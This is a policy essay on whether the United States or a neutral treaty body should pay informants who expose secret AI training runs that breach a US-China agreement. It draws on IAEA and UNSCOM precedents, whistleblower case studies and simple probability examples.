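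Research is even harder to detect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis in which about half of the technical innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Many ideas have to work at a larger scale before they are useful, so a secret team would become easier to find as it approached a finished system. Until then, a member of the team might be the only source of evidence.

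The same engineer may have information that Washington wants for other reasons. One example is model weights, the numbers an AI system learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the system.

| What she could hand over | What it would prove | What else Washington would gain |
|---|---|---|
| The date, place and size of an undeclared training run | A breach, if the agreement limits such runs | A rough idea of the laboratory's progress |
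| The names of a hidden research team | Little, until inspectors interview them | People to recruit, sanction or charge |
| The real job records behind a false declaration | A breach | Details of the laboratory's capacity and customers |
| Training code | A breach only if the agreement bans the method | Trade secrets |
| Model weights | Possibly that the system can do more than China declared | The system itself |
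| Plans for military use | A breach only if the agreement covers that use | Military secrets |

An insider reporting an undeclared run would need to supply only a few facts that inspectors could check. If the bounty is meant for verification, the American government should therefore refuse code and weights, and delete any it receives. But nobody outside that government could confirm that it had done so. After the CIA deputy director's remarks about spying on Chinese AI companies, Beijing would presumably assume that Washington kept everything.

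### Why Washington might act alone

The best argument for a national bounty is speed. Governments could take years to negotiate a treaty body that pays informants, whereas RFJ already has a Tor channel, a review committee and money. Congress would have to add AI to the law, but it added election interference in a single defense act. Washington might reasonably prefer an existing channel, even an imperfect one, because evidence of a secret training run may be useful for only a few months.

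A bounty might also deter cheating, because a government with a secret project has to trust everyone who works on it. The invented figures below show the chance that at least one person reports the project within a year, assuming each person decides independently.

| Situation | Each person's chance of reporting | Project with 200 people | Project with 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bounty | 0.5% | 63% | 10% |
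| The bounty doubles each person's chance | 1% | 87% | 18% |
| The rival tightens security and the chance falls to half the original | 0.25% | 39% | 5% |

Washington's bounty could make exposure of a 200-person project considerably more likely, or it could make exposure less likely. Nobody has measured how AI researchers would respond to such an offer, or to what extent tighter security would discourage them, so any estimate of the net effect is a guess.

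The number of potential witnesses may also shrink. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect. A secret project might then need 20 people instead of 200, and even a bounty that doubled each person's chance of reporting would probably fail to produce a report. Relying mainly on informants for verification would be a mistake if the work is moving to AI systems, which a bounty cannot motivate to report.

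### How the offer could backfire

China was restricting its AI specialists' travel well before an American bounty could have been the reason. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The following month The Information reported that the AI company DeepSeek had taken some employees' passports. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving the country while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. China later blocked the sale.

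A bounty could give Chinese officials a reason to extend these limits to junior researchers. Some people who now discuss safety problems with foreign colleagues would then stop traveling. A bounty would also make inspectors' work harder. Scher suggests that inspectors could interview a researcher while an official from the researcher's own country watched. If Washington were offering $5 million for the same facts, that official would have to wonder whether the researcher was trying to earn it, and the researcher would have good reason to say as little as possible.

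The offer could also damage the exchange of warnings about accidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on the channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026. One of them, Paul Triolo, said how long it lasted would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. A useful warning has to describe the system that failed. If Washington were paying for inside information, a Chinese official might fear that each warning would show RFJ which laboratory to advertise to next, and might therefore send vaguer warnings or none.

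Talks can survive a spy scandal, at least for a while. In November 2026, allegations about Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese spy strengthened calls in Washington for tighter chip controls. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the allegations had not come up when Trump and Xi met that month, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is only mildly reassuring, because leaders can leave an embarrassing allegation off the agenda, but Beijing would find it harder to ignore a public offer to pay its engineers for disclosing secrets.

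### What happened in Iran and Iraq

The IAEA's work in Iran shows that an international body can use governments' intelligence without simply adopting their conclusions. In 2005 the United States shared documents that reportedly came from a laptop taken out of Iran. They described work on explosives and a missile warhead, and Iran called them forgeries. The governments that supplied such material barred the agency from giving Iran copies of much of it, so Iran had to answer accusations without full access to the documents behind them.

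The agency checked the documents against other governments' material and its own findings before its November 2011 report. In December 2015, ten years after the first documents arrived, it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and had continued some activities afterwards. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009. Similarly, Washington could buy a tip about an AI laboratory in a week and still wait years for other governments to accept what it meant.

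Inspectors did better when they had something to measure. In September 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said publicly that a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran, was a secret nuclear store. Samples the IAEA took there in February 2019 contained uranium particles, although Iran had never declared the site. Governments that distrusted Israel could still accept the laboratory results.

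AI work may leave no comparable evidence. Inspectors who followed a tip to a data center could look for undeclared chips or unexplained electricity bills. But if a few people had developed a forbidden training method on eight chips, they could erase the files and put the chips to another use. The only evidence left would be the word of the engineer who reported them.

The UN inspectors in Iraq had a much worse experience with intelligence agencies. The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which began searching Iraq for banned weapons in 1991, borrowed many of its experts from governments and used photographs from American spy planes. It also approved some eavesdropping to find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. In early 1999 The Washington Post reported that American intelligence had also used equipment hidden in UNSCOM's camera network to listen to Iraq's military for nearly three years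 without telling the commission.

These reports supported Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies and made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, but they did not end the inspections. Iraq had stopped cooperating in October 1998, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with a commission that employed its own staff, and weapons inspectors did not return until November 2002. A UN panel had meanwhile advised that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors.

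A national AI bounty would do less direct damage than the hidden equipment in Iraq, because Washington would use its own informants, not the inspectors' tools. However, Washington would keep everything the informants supplied and choose what to pass on. If its tips determined which laboratories the inspectors visited, China could suspect that the inspectors were collecting information for American intelligence. The inspectors would need the power to reject a tip and a firm rule against telling Washington anything they did not tell the other parties.

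### Why the same tip persuades some governments less

Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has broken an agreement. It then receives a tip from an engineer, and judges that it would get such a tip 30 percent of the time if China had broken the agreement and 10 percent of the time if it had not. The tip is three times as likely if there was a breach, so the odds of a breach rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 percent.

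Brazil, in this example, starts from the same 10 percent but has only Washington's word that the tip is genuine. It suspects that Washington might invent a tip if it had no real one. An invented tip could appear whether or not China had cheated, so the more often Brazil expects Washington to invent tips, the less it can learn from one. The last column adds a finding by inspectors that is ten times more likely if China has cheated than if it has not, and assumes that everyone trusts the inspectors.

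| Chance that Washington would invent a tip if it had none | How many times likelier the tip is under a breach | Probability of a breach after the tip | Probability after the inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 25% | 77% |
| 10% | 1.9 | 18% | 68% |
| 47% | 1.2 | 12% | 57% |

The ratio falls to 1.2 only if a government thinks Washington would fabricate evidence almost half the time. Some governments might be that suspicious after the American claims about Iraq's mobile weapons factories. Even mild suspicion removes nearly half of the increase from 10 to 25 percent.

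Washington may have good reasons to be confident but be unable to share them. Its officers may know the engineer's name and job, and may have compared her account with intercepted messages. If they published those details, Chinese investigators could identify her. The other parties would therefore see an anonymous summary from a government that competes with China and benefits from the accusation. They might also suspect that Washington had withheld reports from informants who said China was complying.

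The inspectors' finding alone would raise Brazil's estimate of the probability that China has broken the agreement from 10 to 53 percent, and the tip adds only four points if Brazil is very suspicious. For Brazil, the tip is useful almost entirely because inspectors can use it to decide where to look. Washington should be cautious as well, because at its estimate of 25 percent, China is still three times as likely to have kept the agreement as to have broken it. That would justify asking for an inspection, but hardly withdrawing from the agreement.

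### Talks that have set few limits

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. They established it in Washington in September, along with the channel for incidents. Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, in statements quoted by ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

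In November Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would adopt "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their contents or when negotiations would start. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on November 27, but no available report confirms that it did.

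None of this limits how either country trains AI. If Washington offered a bounty for Chinese AI insiders now, it would be paying for information about work that China has a right to do, and Beijing could fairly call that espionage. Washington could avoid this problem by preparing the legislation but not advertising the bounty until there was an agreement to verify.

The closest thing to a promise whose breach an insider could expose came out of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Nor has either explained which operations count as major. To prove a breach, an engineer would probably have to describe how a Chinese weapons system makes decisions.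 That description would be a military secret, so an American bounty for proof of a breach would also be a bounty for Chinese military secrets.

### If Beijing made the same offer

If Beijing advertised $5 million and a home in Shanghai to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google who reported undeclared training runs, Washington would almost certainly treat anyone who accepted as a criminal. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. While secretly working with Chinese companies, he had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. Each count of economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison.

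Ding took technical documents to build a business, so his case differs from that of someone who reports only the date and place of a training run. But the law covers taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, and a laboratory could argue that its training schedule is a trade secret. TAG24 reported that the White House has also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and it would be unlikely to assume that Beijing's intentions were innocent.

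Washington could reply that American engineers don't need a foreign bounty. They can go to Congress or a newspaper, and since January 2026 California has protected some AI employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. A Chinese engineer has no outlet as safe as these, so the case for offering her one from abroad is stronger. This reply fails if the United States hides a forbidden training run inside a classified program, because an American who told a reporter about it could go to prison too.

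The American offer could still produce useful intelligence, but the US government could not jail Americans for answering an identical Chinese offer and expect China to accept the American one as verification.

A practical way to apply the test is to ask whether Washington would promise not to prosecute an American who told Beijing only the date, place and size of a training run that broke the agreement. If so, Washington could ask Beijing for the same promise, which would protect a Chinese engineer better than anything RFJ can offer her. Otherwise, it should expect Beijing to treat her much as an American court treated Ding, or worse.

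## Designing rewards paid by a neutral treaty body

A treaty could bar the United States and China from punishing anyone who reports a breach of an AI agreement, and could set up a neutral body to receive the reports and pay for them. Leo Szilard, a physicist who helped start the American atomic bomb project, had earlier suggested large rewards for citizens who exposed secret violations of a disarmament agreement. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included rewards in their 1958 plan for a stronger United Nations, along with asylum for informants and their families.

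Others put more weight on duty. Seymour Melman of Columbia University edited a study of disarmament inspection, also in 1958, that considered "inspection by the people" and whether the public would support it. In the 1990s the physicist Joseph Rotblat called the idea "societal verification". He wanted each country to pass a law making it a citizen's right and duty to report violations. No major arms control treaty is known to pay citizens for such reports, so the newer proposals for AI have no direct precedent.

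### Money, protection or both

Most of the AI proposals offer informants money as well as protection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggested paying for verified information and providing anonymous channels, legal help and job protection. It classed whistleblowers as national technical means, a broader use of the term than arms control treaties support. Scher and Thiergart described asylum and reporting channels that could withstand intense state surveillance, but not payment.

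*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest plan for receiving reports. Employees would report in person inside a building that the inspectors control. The paper also suggests offering asylum and treats money as optional. The inspectors might pay only for claims they could confirm independently.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban retaliation, void nondisclosure agreements that stop people from reporting breaches, and require the parties to offer asylum to informants and their families. The treaty's article on informants provides for "incentives" without defining them, and money comes up in the notes to another article. Scher's 2026 catalog is more explicit and uses the Securities and Exchange Commission's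 awards of 10 to 30 percent as a direct model.

That model would need changing, because a treaty body is unlikely to collect a fine from the United States or China. The body would instead have to publish a fixed reward for each kind of breach.

### Thirty people who reported wrongdoing

The best evidence on what such informants want comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, one compiled by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The paper records 58 details about each case, based on interviews, news reports and academic articles, and gives a range where evidence was missing.

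| What they found | Cases out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A moral motive, alone or with others | At least 26 |
| A grudge | At least 10 |
| A financial motive | 8 |
| A wish for protection or anonymity | At least 8 |
| Retaliation | 17 to 20 |
| Death threats | At least 4 |
| Fear of retaliation, which they overcame | At least 13 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report, which they overcame | At least 12 |

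Money looks unimportant in this sample partly because only four of the 30 people used a procedure that could have paid them. Everyone in the sample reported successfully, so the figures cannot show what would have persuaded people who kept quiet. Most of the cases were American, and few of these people risked execution. Beri and Baker acknowledge that the sample is small and overrepresents famous cases. They still recommend both money and protection, and suggest paying AI informants more than the usual 10 to 30 percent unless the fines are very large. They cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report, though results were mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

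Half of the 30 people first took their concerns to someone inside their own organization, and at least 25 eventually went outside it. In a secret state project, telling a manager first could get an engineer arrested before any inspector had heard of her. Beri and Baker propose an advice service for people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. A treaty body would need a similar service, and would have to tell project staff about it before they found anything wrong.

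### Making a report safely

The body should first define what it will pay for. Scher and colleagues would ban AI training runs above 10^24 operations (basic arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a monitored facility. An engineer can check a job log or a room full of chips against these limits.

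The draft also protects reports about any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. This provision is much harder to apply because AI researchers disagree about which activities pose that risk. If rewards covered these reports, the body would have to settle a scientific dispute before it could pay for one. It would do better to pay only for listed, measurable breaches and protect anyone who reports a wider danger in good faith.

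The engineer then needs a way to report that her government doesn't control. Tor hides internet traffic, but it doesn't help if a camera is pointed at her desk or her employer has tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues would therefore require each state to send relevant staff to the inspectors' building at regular intervals. All visits would last the same time, so a long conversation would not give anyone away. The state might send impostors or leave out the people who know most, but inspectors could check names against published research and test whether visitors understood the jobs they claimed to do. Anyone in the group could also reveal the deception.

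Even with these precautions, a fact that only a few people knew can identify its source. Before using a report, the body should ask the informant how many people knew each fact, leave out those most likely to identify her and, if necessary, wait until she has left the country.

A serious flaw in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is that it requires the treaty body to protect informants' identities but also to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Chinese engineer's report about her own laboratory would therefore go to Beijing. Removing her name might not hide her identity if the report described a meeting that only four people attended. The treaty should exempt informants' reports from this sharing rule. A small team with no nationals of the accused state could keep the reports and give every party the same edited summary.

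The team should also remove secrets that have nothing to do with the breach. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to collect fewer of them. An employee would sit at a supervised computer and read what her employer had told the inspectors about her work. Neither the inspectors nor her employer's representative could see the screen. She could then say that an entry was false without handing over any code. The inspectors would copy only a short digital fingerprint of the declaration, to make sure she had seen the same one as everyone else.

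Inspectors might still press employees for trade secrets. Under the same proposal, the parties would agree on the permitted questions in advance, and employees could tell their governments if inspectors asked anything else. But a government could use that right to interrogate every employee who returned from an interview. Inspectors should therefore ask each employee the same questions, so that an honest account of the interview would not show who had reported something.

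### From a report to an inspection

A treaty body would have to expect planted reports. A state might send false reports about itself to make the inspectors look foolish, or about a rival to get inspectors into a sensitive building. A state with something to hide could also try to use up the year's inspections on empty warehouses, because the draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to a suspected site) a year in any one country.

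The body should therefore find a second, independent piece of evidence before it uses an inspection. This might be power records, chip sales or another witness. It should also keep several visits in reserve for the end of the year. The body would need enough staff to check tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024 and paid awards to 47 people. A treaty body would have fewer potential informants, but each tip could take longer to check.

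Beri and Baker point out that false reports do the most damage when they succeed. A state that expects punishment whether or not it cheats has less reason to comply. Paying only for confirmed reports would not stop an intelligence service from filing false reports if it isn't interested in the money.

Under the draft treaty, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This might catch someone removing a truckload of chips, but not someone inside erasing files.

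The bigger problem is getting an inspection approved. The draft requires consensus on an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. An AI treaty with two council members could not use this rule, so it would need more members or an outside judge. Scher suggests international search warrants, perhaps approved by a judge whose appointment the host country had accepted.

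Even without the veto, states might not use the procedure. Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty. A government may not want to accuse a trading partner, or may fear an accusation in return. The treaty body should therefore be able to start an inspection itself when an informant's report passes its checks.

An inspection can also expose the informant. If the body visits four declared data centers on the same day and only one visit follows a tip, the state cannot easily tell which one. Extra visits won't disguise a tip about a hidden site, because nobody would believe that inspectors had picked it by chance. The informant and her family should be abroad before inspectors go there.

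### Deciding, paying and protecting

After the inspection, technical experts should decide whether a listed breach took place and publish their reasons. The governments can then argue about how to respond. Payment should depend only on the experts' finding. If it also needed the council's approval, the accused state could punish the informant by blocking her money.

The body could pay the informant in two stages. It would cover travel and living costs once its own checks supported her report, and pay the rest after the finding. She should be able to collect the money years later if spending it sooner would expose her, and to appeal to an independent panel if the body refused to pay. At least six of the 30 people Beri and Baker studied had taken part in the wrongdoing they reported, so the treaty should set how much an informant's own involvement reduces her reward.

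The treaty body could pay everyone who attends an interview the same small fee, whatever they say, so that engineers at compliant laboratories also earn something. This would compensate people for their time without giving them a reason to accuse anyone.

Relatives are harder to protect. Scher and colleagues would extend protection to family members and close associates, provide travel documents and count any mistreatment as a breach of the treaty. But the body cannot ask a government to leave a particular family alone without revealing who the informant is, so it should move relatives out first where it can. If some stay behind and the government identifies the informant, the body should have the right to meet those relatives privately every few months, and the treaty should count failure to produce them as a breach. The body must also be free not to act on a report when doing so would probably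 get someone killed.

The parties should pay into the reward fund in advance, so that none of them can withhold money when an informant exposes it.

### National, neutral or mixed

Under a mixed scheme, governments could keep gathering tips through their own services but would pass relevant facts to the treaty body, which would check the information and decide whether to inspect. The body would also offer its own rewards, and governments would stop advertising theirs.

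| | National bounty | Neutral reward | Mixed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once the paying state's law allows it | Years to negotiate and staff | Governments can collect tips at once, but checking waits for the treaty body |
| Credibility to all parties | Low, because one rival chooses what to disclose | High if every party helps to appoint the staff | Depends on whether inspectors find evidence of their own |
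| Secrecy | One government holds the informant's name | An international staff offers more places for a leak | The government can withhold the name and pass on only the facts |
| Reach | Anyone who sees the offer and dares to answer | Best for staff at declared laboratories | Declared laboratories and some hidden projects |
| Safety | The informant is probably a criminal at home | The treaty protects her, if her government obeys it | Her protection depends on which channel she uses |
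| Risk of escalation | High, because the rival sees espionage | Low, because the rival has agreed to the procedure | Moderate, because the rival may think the body is laundering stolen secrets |

A reward from a neutral body works best for known laboratories, whose staff the inspectors can meet regularly. It works less well for a hidden project, because the state will not send that project's staff to the inspectors' building. National intelligence services are more likely to find those people, as they did with several undeclared nuclear programs. The mixed scheme is therefore the most useful of the three, provided the treaty body stays more independent of intelligence services than UNSCOM did in Iraq.

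Baker and colleagues mention another compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Such an office could open sooner than an international body, but the accused state would still know who paid the interviewers.

### Would a state that jails informants agree?

A government that jails people for disclosing secrets may refuse to sign a treaty that pays its own employees to report on it. Or it may sign and then intimidate those employees into silence. Iraq had to allow private interviews with its weapons scientists in 2002, but few of them accepted.

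In return, supporters can offer each government the same access to its rival's employees. Under the draft treaty, members could also keep buying and using advanced chips, while exports to non-members would be tightly restricted. A government that wanted either benefit might accept a narrow reporting rule limited to the date, place and size of a forbidden training run. Negotiators could start with interviews and protection and add payment later, since it looks most like recruitment.

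Inspectors could also notice some kinds of false consent. If a laboratory's senior engineers kept missing their appointments, or gave identical answers, the other parties could ask why. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. They also raise the possibility of training AI research systems to report violations, which might help if projects come to employ very few people. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would then know about the cheating.

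None of this helps much if a government sends every employee on time after privately warning them that informants will be punished. Suppose the other parties think there is a 10 percent chance that it is running a secret project. If a project that size would normally have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one report in a year, and nobody makes false reports, a year without reports lowers their estimate to about 4 percent. If fear cuts the chance of a report to 5 percent, their estimate falls only to 9.5 percent. The other parties should therefore take a report from such a country seriously but not be reassured when none arrives.
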